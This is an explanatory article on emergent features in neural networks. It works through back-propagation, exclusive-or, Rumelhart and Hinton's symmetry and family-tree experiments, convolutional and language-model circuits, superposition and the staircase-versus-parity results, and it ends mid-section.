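# Emergent behaviour and internal change in multilayer neural networks

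## What do the designers of a multilayer network specify, and what is left to training?

A multilayer neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in successive layers. It turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a guess at the digit shown. The connections between units have numerical weights that determine the output for each input, and a training procedure adjusts these weights until the outputs come close to targets supplied by the designers. Image recognisers and large language models are both networks of this kind, with language models trained to predict the next word of a text. The designers supply no targets for the units between input and output. Researchers often describe what forms in those units, and the resulting behaviour, as "emergent". They use the word in several senses, and whether any of them applies to a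 given network depends first on what its designers specified.

### Units, layers and training

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Grosse, in *Lecture 2, Part 1*, a set of teaching notes, writes the result, which is the unit's activation, as

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

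where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and φ the nonlinear function, also known as the activation function. A positive weight lets an input push the activation up, a negative one lets it push the activation down, and the bias acts as a movable threshold. The simplest φ is a hard threshold, which gives 1 if the sum exceeds zero and 0 otherwise. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth version of it. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero; *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, recommends it as the default.

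The units of the input layer hold the data, and those of the output layer give the answer. All other units are hidden units. A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity with which the layer encodes it, and a feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the outputs are, called the loss. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used half the sum of the squared differences between each output y and its target d, taken over all output units and all examples: E = ½ Σ(y − d)². With the examples held constant, E depends only on the weights and biases, and can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of those values. To move downhill, gradient descent changes each weight w by −ε ∂E/∂w at every step, where ∂E/∂w is the slope of E with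 respect to that weight and the learning rate ε scales the step. Back-propagation, the subject of the next section, computes these slopes for the hidden layers.

Designers start training from small random weights. If all the weights began equal, hidden units with the same connections would receive identical error signals, change identically and never come to differ.

### Who decides what

The designers choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers, the number of units in each, the connections between them and the activation function. They also choose the training examples with their targets, the loss, the optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes) and the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. Training sets the final weights. The training examples specify only what the output layer should produce, while the states of hidden units, as Rumelhart and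 colleagues put it, "are not specified by the task". By adjusting the weights into these hidden units, the learning procedure determines what they respond to and represent.

The designers still have indirect influence. A layer with few units can carry only limited information, and training on different examples would favour different features. *Deep Feedforward Networks* describes the designer as choosing a broad family of functions and leaving the optimisation procedure to find a good one.

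Earlier networks left less to training. The perceptron of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had a "retina" of sensory units, a layer of association units and one or more response units. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) gave each association unit random connections from the retina and a fixed threshold. Learning altered only the unit's "value", the strength of the impulses it sent onwards. Rosenblatt (1962) then made fixed incoming connections part of his definition of a simple perceptron. Rumelhart and colleagues later described such feature detectors as "fixed by hand", which is a little misleading, since the fixed connections in the 1958 model were chosen at random. Either way, an association unit's response to a given input never changed, and training could only reweight features that were there from the start.

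Rosenblatt proved that, for any retina of on-off points, a simple perceptron with fixed features can represent every possible classification of the patterns. His construction gives each possible pattern its own association unit, with excitatory connections from the points that are on in that pattern, inhibitory connections from the points that are off, and a threshold so high that only an exact match activates it. A weight of +1 or −1 from that unit to the response unit then determines the pattern's class. Because the construction needs one association unit per pattern, a ten-by-ten retina would require 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. Rosenblatt considered the solution uneconomical and of little practical interest. It also cannot generalize to patterns absent from training, because training never changes the weights from those patterns' units.

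Rosenblatt remarked in the same place that a system with no association units, in which the retina feeds the response unit directly, cannot represent every classification. Exclusive-or is the standard small example of one it cannot represent.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit could compute it, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b. The four cases then impose four conditions:

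- for the input (0, 0) the output is 0, so b ≤ 0;
- for (1, 0) the output is 1, so w₁ + b > 0;
- for (0, 1) the output is 1, so w₂ + b > 0;
- for (1, 1) the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is at most zero, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, however long the training, because a single weight can only move the output in one direction. Changing the second input from 0 to 1 should raise the output when the first input is 0 and lower it when the first input is 1. A purely linear model with squared error also fails. *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows that its best fit is an output of 0.5 for all four inputs.

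One hidden layer removes the difficulty. Grosse restates exclusive-or as "at least one input is 1, but not both" and gives each half of the phrase its own hidden unit. The first, h₁, is on when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 exceeds zero. The second, h₂, is on when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 exceeds zero. The output unit is on when h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 exceeds zero. (Other numbers would serve as well.)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ (at least one) | h₂ (both) | output |
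|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the smallest clear case of a process that the rest of the subject depends on. Each hidden unit combines the raw inputs into a feature that neither input carries alone (aggregation). The output unit receives only these features and combines them in turn (re-aggregation). A deeper network repeats the second step, with each layer building on the features of the one before. In the example, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share no active unit but need the same answer. The hidden layer gives them the same pattern, so a single further layer of weights can produce that answer.

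Without φ, each layer only multiplies and adds, and a network of any depth can compute only what a single linear layer can. The first layer computes W₁x and the second computes W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, and W₂W₁ is just another table of weights. The same holds for a hundred layers. Biases don't change this, because they merge into a single bias.

The ReLU network for exclusive-or in *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows what the nonlinear function does. Its hidden units compute h₁ = max{0, x₁ + x₂} and h₂ = max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 1}, and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), this gives the correct outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0. Without the two maxima, the output reduces to 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which gives 2, 1, 1 and 0. Only the output for (0, 0) changes, because the second hidden unit now computes −1 there, which the ReLU had replaced with zero.

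*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, compares a hand-made network with a trained one on a task where the output should be on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The hand-made network had a single hidden unit, and the inputs were also connected directly to the output. The hidden unit came on only when both inputs were on, and then suppressed the output through a weight of −2. They then trained a network of the same shape from random weights, and after 558 passes through the four input patterns it gave the right answers in a different way. Its hidden unit came on when neither input was on and switched the output off, while the direct connections switched the output off when both inputs were on. The chapter calls this a sort of mirror image of the hand-made design. Both networks fully meet the specification, and nothing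 in it favours one hidden unit over the other.

Training did not always succeed. In hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, Rumelhart and colleagues twice saw it settle at a point where no small change to the weights lowered the loss and the network output 0.5 for two of the four patterns. Both failures occurred in a version with two hidden units and no direct connections.

### Three claims in one word

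The trained exclusive-or network has an internal feature that nobody specified, but its behaviour is what its designers asked for. People who call a network "emergent" usually mean more than this. Rogers and Luccioni, in *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, found at least four uses of "emergent properties" in the research literature. One of them, a property learned from the training data, is the expected result of successful training, and they suggest calling it "learned" instead. The others, together with an older sense from the study of complex systems, make three claims: that nobody specified the behaviour, that it appeared abruptly, or that it is novel.

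A behaviour is unspecified if the designers neither programmed it nor set it as a training target. Checking this means comparing the behaviour with the specification, which is easy for exclusive-or because there are only four examples. It is hard for a language model, because the targets are the successive words of an enormous body of text, and whatever the text contains is in some sense a target. Rogers and Luccioni therefore distinguish two claims. The weaker is that the developers did not know the relevant material was in the training data. By that standard, a chatbot's plausible-looking chess moves would count as emergent, even though transcripts of chess games are plentiful on the web. The much stronger claim is that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the behaviour. Testing that claim requires searching the data, but developers of commercial models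 often do not disclose their data, and in 2023 Rogers and Luccioni knew of no adequate method for such a search even where the data were open. A newly written test does not settle the matter either, since it may closely resemble something in the training text.

Whether an ability appears abruptly depends on the shape of its performance curve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the definition most used in academic work comes from Wei and colleagues. In 2022 they counted an ability as emergent if it is absent from smaller models, present in larger ones and not predictable by extrapolation from the smaller ones. One of the standard examples is three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters (weights and biases) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. With only three points and a thirteenfold gap between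 the last two, the results fit a sudden jump and a steep but steady climb about equally well. Telling these apart requires closely spaced measurements over model size or training time, using a score that reflects partial progress, and a search of the training data cannot replace those measurements.

The third claim concerns novelty. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that emergence in the scientific sense requires a coarse-graining, which is a description with fewer variables that still predicts the system's behaviour without the finer detail. Their example is a fluid, whose flow engineers predict from bulk quantities without tracking individual molecules. Showing this kind of emergence in a network would require finding such variables inside it and showing that they are enough to predict its behaviour. A good test score, however surprising,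 is not by itself evidence of this. A later section covers philosophers' other definitions, some of which are more demanding.

In practice, one of these claims can hold without the others. Bulk quantities give a new description of a fluid, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that nothing abrupt has to happen for that description to apply. Conversely, Schaeffer and colleagues produced a sharp "emergent" jump in a shallow autoencoder, a small network that reproduces its own input, through the choice of score, and few people would call that a new kind of behaviour. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) nevertheless treats the various uses of the term as aspects of one phenomenon, the result of processes in nonlinear dynamic systems. That may be right about causes, but evidence for one claim still could not replace evidence for another, because we cannot tell from the steepness of a curve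 what was in the training data or whether a shorter description of the network exists.

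## How does back-propagation determine what hidden units represent?

Hidden units have no targets, but each one affects the loss because its activity feeds later units and, through them, the output. Back-propagation calculates how much, and in which direction, a small change to each weight in the network would change the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues brought the method to wide attention with their 1986 paper in *Nature*, where they noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of it. Seppo Linnainmaa had already described the underlying calculation in 1970 for computations in general, and Paul Werbos had developed it for fitting models to data in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

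### The forward and backward passes

Write yᵢ for the activity of unit i and wⱼᵢ for the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j. In the forward pass, the total input to unit j is

xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ

where the bias counts as the weight from an extra unit whose activity is always 1. The unit's own activity is yⱼ = φ(xⱼ), with the logistic function as φ. The calculation starts at the input layer and proceeds one layer at a time until it reaches the outputs.

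The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the slopes along each path through which one quantity affects another, then adds the results across paths. For a single training example with loss E = ½ Σ(yⱼ − dⱼ)², the calculation has four steps.

1. For an output unit, ∂E/∂yⱼ = yⱼ − dⱼ, which is how far the output lies above its target.
2. The slope with respect to the unit's total input is ∂E/∂xⱼ = (∂E/∂yⱼ) · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ), where yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) is the slope of the logistic function. This quantity is the unit's error signal.
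3. The slope with respect to an incoming weight is ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = (∂E/∂xⱼ) · yᵢ, the error signal times the activity that arrived along that connection.
4. For a unit i in the layer below, ∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ (∂E/∂xⱼ) · wⱼᵢ, where the sum runs over all the units that i feeds.

The last step gives the derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's activity, just as the comparison with a target did for an output unit. The calculation can therefore repeat from the second step, layer by layer, down to the first layer of weights. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Changing each weight slightly and measuring the effect on the loss would instead require a separate forward pass for every weight.

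Rosenblatt's hard threshold would not work here. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, so the second step would give no usable error signal. The logistic function has a slope of ¼ when the unit is half active and almost none when the unit is fully on or off. Weights into half-active units therefore tend to change most. In their book chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues described such units as not yet committed to being on or off, and believed that changing their weights most helped keep learning stable.

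### One weight update

Suppose an input unit with activity 1 feeds a hidden unit through a weight of 0, and the hidden unit has no bias. The hidden unit feeds two output units, A and B. A has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −1 and a target of 1. B has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −0.5 and a target of 0.

In the forward pass, the hidden unit's total input is 0, so its activity is 0.5. The total input to A is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 and the total input to B is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Both outputs are therefore 0.5, and the loss is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

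The backward pass then gives:

- error signal of A: (0.5 − 1) × 0.25 = −0.125;
- error signal of B: (0.5 − 0) × 0.25 = 0.125;
- slope for the hidden unit's activity: (−0.125 × 2) + (0.125 × 1) = −0.125;
- error signal of the hidden unit: −0.125 × 0.25 = −0.03125;
- slope for the weight from the input: −0.03125 × 1 = −0.03125.

With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent raises this weight from 0 to 0.03125. If nothing else changes, a new forward pass gives 0.504 for A, which is closer to its target, and 0.502 for B, which is slightly further from its target. The loss falls to about 0.249. More activity in the hidden unit reduces A's error and increases B's, and gradient descent raised the weight because the hidden unit has a larger weight to A than to B.

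In practice the other weights change in the same step. The weight from the hidden unit to A rises to 2.0625 and the weight to B falls to 0.9375, so the next error signal for the hidden unit will depend even more on A. A small difference in the starting weights can begin specialisation in this way.

The credit assignment problem is how to divide responsibility for an error among the units that contributed to it. Back-propagation solves this locally. A hidden unit receives an error signal only through the units it feeds, in proportion to the weights on those connections. If all its outgoing weights are zero, its error signal is zero and its incoming weights do not change. The calculation does not refer to what the unit represents. Some training examples push the unit's activity up and others push it down, and over many examples it comes to respond to whatever distinction lowers the loss, given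 the current state of the other units. Those units are changing too, so the same unit can end up with different roles in two runs of the same task.

For the two experiments that follow, Rumelhart and colleagues added up the slopes over all training examples (one "sweep") before changing any weight. They also gave the changes momentum, by adding to each one a fraction α of the change before it:

Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w + α Δw(t − 1)

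This speeds up progress where successive slopes point the same way.

### The mirror-symmetry network

The first task was to detect whether a row of six binary inputs reads the same in both directions. As with exclusive-or, no single input indicates the answer, so a network with only direct connections from input to output cannot solve the task. Rumelhart and colleagues used two hidden units, random starting weights between −0.3 and 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9. The network learned the task after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns.

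The weights from the six inputs to the first hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Inputs at mirror-image positions had equal and opposite weights, so the weighted inputs from a symmetric pattern added up to zero. The second hidden unit had almost the same weights with the signs reversed. Both hidden units had negative biases, which kept them off when the inputs cancelled out. The output unit had a bias of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit, so it stayed on unless one of them switched it off.

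| Pattern | Sum into first hidden unit | Sum into second hidden unit | Hidden unit on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 1 0 1 (symmetric) | 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0 | 0 | neither | on |
| 1 0 1 0 0 1 (one pair differs) | 14.2 + 7.2 − 14.2 = 7.2 | −7.1 | first | off |
| 1 1 0 1 0 0 (all pairs differ) | 14.2 − 3.6 − 7.2 = 3.4 | −3.5 | first | off |

In the last pattern, the three mismatches come as close to cancelling as possible, leaving 3.4. The three weight sizes are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, like the place values of a binary number, so each of the eight possible left halves contributes a different sum, which only its mirror image on the right can cancel. With a ratio of 1:2:3, the network would have treated this pattern as symmetric, because 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. The values 1, 2 and 4 are also the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that keep the sum for every asymmetric pattern at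 least one unit away from zero, which may partly explain why training tends towards them.

The second hidden unit is needed because reversing an asymmetric pattern changes the sign of its sum. One hidden unit would detect only 28 of the 56 asymmetric patterns.

In their book chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues called the solution much more elegant than any they had considered, and reported another run that reached the same ratio after 1,208 presentations of each pattern. They explained that they often found such solutions by giving a network more hidden units than it needed, noticing that some went unused, and analysing the result to find a version with fewer. Training found the weights, but the small number of hidden units was probably due in part to what people had learned from earlier networks.

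Training does not always find this solution. In an unreviewed re-run, cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, training solved the task from 20 of 30 random starts. Seventeen of the resulting networks had the 1:2:4 pattern, though the pair of positions with the largest weights varied. The other three used somewhat different ratios. Four of the failed networks classified every pattern as not symmetric, which is right for 56 of the 64 patterns. The re-run coded the inputs as −1 and +1 and used a higher learning rate, so its success rate may not apply to the original set-up. Kolen and Pollack, in experiments on simple functions, likewise found back-propagation extremely sensitive to the starting weights. Rumelhart and colleagues had written that training very rarely gets stuck in a poor solution, except in networks with just enough connections for the task. A symmetry detector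 with two hidden units is such a network.

Because training covered all 64 patterns, the experiment does not test generalization. It provides a set of weights that people can interpret, and the family-tree experiment was designed to go further.

### Local and distributed representation

In a local representation, one unit stands for each entity. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrast this with a distributed representation, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas each have their own unit, changing the connections of the chimpanzee unit does not affect the network's response to gorillas. If the two apes instead have similar patterns over the same units, the changes also make the network tend to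 associate gorillas with onions. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes can confine the preference to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

Hinton and colleagues list this automatic generalization among the "emergent properties" of distributed representations. It follows directly from the overlap between patterns, so its usefulness depends on which patterns overlap. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenters had usually chosen the overlaps themselves. The family-tree network was an attempt to learn the overlaps through training.

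### The family-tree network

An English family and an Italian family each have twelve members. Their trees are isomorphic, meaning that every English person has an Italian counterpart in the same position. The network receives a person and one of twelve relationships, such as "father" or "aunt", and must produce every relative who fits. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, it should activate the output units for both of Colin's aunts. There are 104 such questions. Eight of them have two answers, which makes 112 separate facts, the number given in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000).

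The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships, one per person and one per relationship. Each group feeds its own set of six hidden units. Both sets feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. Training used 100 of the 104 questions and lasted 1,500 sweeps. After each update, every weight shrank by 0.2%, which is called weight decay.

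Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, examined the weights from the input units for the 24 people to their six hidden units. The first hidden unit mainly separated English from Italian people. Most of the others did not depend on nationality, so counterparts such as Christopher and Roberto had very similar codes. The second unit encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and the sixth encoded the branch of the family.

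The equations of the backward pass suggest how this happens. The weights out of Christopher's input unit change only when that unit is active, because the slope for a weight is the error signal times the incoming activity. The error signals return through the central layer, whose weights are shared by all 24 people. Once those weights handle the two families similarly in some respect, the error signals for Christopher and Roberto become similar too, which makes their codes more alike. The later layers can then use features instead of names. For example, if the person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer must also be old, in either family. Hinton called such a rule a micro-inference.

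None of the six units for people encoded their sex, which Hinton found surprising at first. The likely reason is that all twelve relationship terms, such as "aunt", fix the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question adds no information. One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. Hinton thought a neutral term such as "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the sex of the person in the question. The features therefore reflect the questions the researchers chose to ask rather than a general description of the families.

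Hinton (1989) pointed out in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that whether such a code counts as distributed depends on the terms used to describe it. The layer represents Colin as a pattern over six units, but its representation of nationality is close to local, with one unit for the distinction.

### Four test questions

The *Nature* paper states that the network generalized correctly to the four questions left out of training. Hinton's conference paper reports two complete runs from different random weights. The network answered all four questions correctly in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit had an activity above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5.

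The hidden features must have contributed to the seven correct answers out of eight. With 24 people to choose from, that score is too high to be luck, and direct associations between the person in the question and the person in the answer cannot explain it. In each test question, the two had never occurred together in training, while the first person had occurred with others, so a direct association would have counted against the right answer.

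But four questions are weak evidence of how far the ability extends, and the network had trained on 96% of the possible questions. In their 2000 paper, Paccanaro and Hinton wrote that the network had problems generalizing when more than four facts were missing from training. They also noted that nothing guaranteed that the layer encoding the person in the question would use the same features as the layer encoding the answer. Their alternative method represents people as vectors and relationships as matrices. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, they claimed that it generalized better on family relationships than any previously published method.

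Hinton's experiment also left uncertain whether the network transferred knowledge from one family to the other, since it could in principle fill a gap in the English tree from other English facts alone. His evidence for transfer was the similarity of the codes, together with a slight tendency in all four test cases to activate the counterpart of the right answer in the other family. In *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012) objected that the test items were unsuitable and that the experiment had no control condition. They corrected both faults in their own study, and the results supported Hinton's conclusion, so the evidence for transfer is now stronger than it was after the original experiment.

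### What the network can be said to have discovered

Hinton deliberately kept the features out of the input. Each person had a single input unit, so Colin's input was no more like Charlotte's than like Alfonso's, and any overlap between people in the hidden layer had to come from training. Mitchell and Bowers (2021) observe that in research on generalization in networks, experimenters have often introduced shared features themselves, through careful input coding or pre-training. They dispute the common view that networks need such overlap to generalize at all.

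The researchers created the regularity behind that overlap, however, by building two trees of identical shape. Without it, a code that mostly ignores nationality would have been much less useful. They also made 24 people share six hidden units, which rules out one unit per person. Such a bottleneck produces shared codes even when there is no regularity to discover. In another experiment from the book chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to reproduce eight unrelated patterns, no two more alike than any other two, through three hidden units. It developed a compact code in which each hidden unit helped represent several patterns. The bottleneck therefore explains why the family-tree network's code is shared, while the similarity between the codes of people in similar positions comes from the facts in the training set.

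The effect of weight decay is harder to isolate. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours small weights. It can also spread one feature over two units, since two half-sized weights incur a smaller penalty than one full-sized weight. Hinton added it to make the weights easier to interpret. Without it, the network reached a negligible error on the training questions after only 573 sweeps, but the published weights come from the longer training with decay. Decay was therefore unnecessary for learning the facts, though it may have been necessary for features as clean as those in the published diagrams.

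Humans also chose the names of the features. Hinton suggested a more neutral description, in which each unit divides the 24 people into those who activate it and those who do not, and a good set of divisions makes the regularities easy to express. "Generation" is our name for one such division. The 1986 papers name what three of the six units encode but do not report switching a unit off to see which answers change, so the evidence that the network uses generation as we would is indirect.

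What remains for training is fairly specific. The researchers did not specify which divisions the hidden units would make, which unit would make which, or what weights would connect them to the answers. In that sense the features were unspecified, and it is reasonable to say that the network discovered them. It did not discover the family structure in the stronger sense of finding something its makers did not know, since they had drawn both trees. (The symmetry network comes closer to that, because its makers had not thought of its solution.)

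Hinton wanted to say that the 100 training questions implicitly contained the answers to the other four and that the network extracted them. He did not, because the claim would require a general theory of how a set of examples should be extended to new cases, and he knew of none. He could show only that, in particular domains, the learning procedure extended the examples in ways people consider sensible.

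## How does a network build features out of other features?

Hinton could interpret the first hidden layer of the family-tree network because its weights connected directly to inputs with known meanings. Weights in deeper layers connect to other hidden units, so they are hard to interpret until we know what those units respond to. Image networks are convenient for tracing features from one layer to the next because people can look at the patterns that activate a unit.

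### From edges to objects

A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of an image. The results form a map of where the filter's feature occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to a stack of these maps, so each of its units combines features from a small neighbourhood. Units in later layers depend on larger and larger areas of the image.

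In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. To see what activated a unit in a later layer, they set every other activation in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, down to the pixels, which produced a picture of the structures in the photograph that had activated the unit. They did this for each feature's nine strongest responses to photographs outside the training set.

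Second-layer features responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer features responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. The fourth layer had features for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had features for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying poses. A small shift or enlargement of a photograph changed the first layer's activity a great deal and the top layer's much less.

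These pictures show only what is present when a feature responds strongly. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that the feature responded to grass in the background. Grass may help identify the animal standing on it, but it is not part of the animal.

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the network's answer changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the most probable label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In another photograph, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to text on a car, but the answer depended most on the wheel. The strength of a feature's response is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the output.

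### Texture and local patches

A unit that responds to dog faces might require eyes, a nose and ears in the right places, or it might require only fur and a few dark spots. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whole networks on images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the images by texture, while people nearly always classified them by shape.

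In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced a network that evaluates small image patches separately and adds up the evidence, so it cannot use how the patches are arranged. With patches 33 pixels wide, its five most probable labels included the right one for more than 85% of ImageNet test images. High accuracy on ImageNet therefore does not show that a network assembles parts into wholes.

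The preference for texture depends heavily on the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, texture no longer predicted the category, and the same type of network learned to classify images mostly by shape. A much larger image model, described in 2023 by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google, also classified by shape in most cases where shape and texture conflicted. These tests measure the behaviour of whole networks, and finding out whether a particular unit depends on an arrangement of parts requires examining its weights.

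### Reading circuits from the weights

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the weights of InceptionV1, another ImageNet network, to look for circuits. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation.

One example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each responds to curved edges in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. Its main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. In a convolutional network, a grid of weights links each pair of units, with one weight for each relative position. The grids here are five by five. In the grid linking a simpler curve detector to a full one of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with zero or small negative weights around them. The full detector therefore responds most when short curved segments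 occur at successive points along a longer curve. Segments in the opposite orientation inhibit it, because the weights from their detectors are negative.

To test this account, Olah and colleagues used it to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result largely reproduced the behaviour of the trained units. This is better evidence than a picture of what the units respond to strongly, because weights based on a wrong account would probably not have reproduced that behaviour. They still did not understand the role of many small weights.

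Several layers later, a car detector combines features for windows and wheels. Its weights favour windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom, so their rough arrangement affects its response. The network also has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers before later units combine them and respond to either. Some units in these pathways detect a head joined to a neck and respond to the head only on the correct side. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had found this solution, because a unit that ignored the positions of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

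People had not thought of some other features, such as high-low frequency detectors. These respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Both these detectors and the curve detectors also appeared in several other image networks, although Olah and colleagues called their evidence for this recurrence anecdotal.

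### Superposition

In the layer after its car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over a number of units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than devoting a unit to cars. Elsewhere in the network, one unit responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, which have no visible property in common. Olah and colleagues called the spreading of features across shared units superposition, and suggested that it lets a layer hold more features than it has units.

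Suppose, for example, that a layer has to represent three features with only two units, whose activities can be negative. Each feature has a direction in the plane of the two activities, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0) for cars, (−0.5, 0.87) for dogs and (−0.5, −0.87) for boats. The next layer has one ReLU unit per feature, whose weights are the two coordinates of that feature's direction.

- A car alone gives the activities (1, 0). The sums into the three later units are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0.
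- A car and a dog together give (0.5, 0.87). The sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

A car alone is recovered perfectly. When two features occur together, each is recovered at only half strength, so the scheme works best for features that rarely coincide. Larger layers can store many more features because, although a layer of n units has only n directions at right angles, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored more features than they had units when the features were rarely active together.

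Superposition makes circuits harder to interpret. If one unit helps represent five features and feeds another that also helps represent five, the weight between them affects 25 pairs of features. To address this, researchers have looked for features among directions in a layer's activity instead of among its units.

### A two-step circuit in a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used an additional network trained to express the model's internal activity through a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its links show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

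*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives a simple example, a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph describes the substitute features, so it could misrepresent the model itself. To check, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features in the original model with those for California, and it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route operated alongside a shortcut.

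Some of these circuits are active in more than one language. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted an example where the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits.

The Texas features are closer to an intermediate result in a calculation than to a whole built from parts, since Dallas is not a component of Texas in the way that a wheel is a component of a car. Later features depend on earlier ones, but not always as a whole depends on its parts. In a few circuits, researchers have confirmed how this dependence works by rebuilding the weights or altering the activity. But an individual unit often contributes to several features, and a network may never build a representation of the whole object if a few textures are enough to predict its label.

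### Staircases and parity

Gradient descent follows only the current slope of the loss, so for training to find an intermediate feature, that feature has to be useful before the later feature built from it exists.

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with two target functions. The network received 30 inputs, each +1 or −1. One target was the parity of ten of them, which is their product. Exclusive-or is parity with two inputs. The other target was a staircase function, a sum that begins x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and continues until its last term is the same product of ten inputs. A five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly, acquiring its terms in order of length. With the same settings, it learned nothing useful about the parity.

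The three-term staircase f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ shows why. The table gives the correlation of each candidate feature with each of the two targets, meaning the average of feature times target over all possible inputs.

| Candidate feature | Parity x₁x₂x₃ | Staircase f |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1 |

Knowing one or two of the relevant inputs doesn't help predict the parity, because the third input is equally likely to keep or flip the product's sign. For the staircase, x₁ alone is informative.

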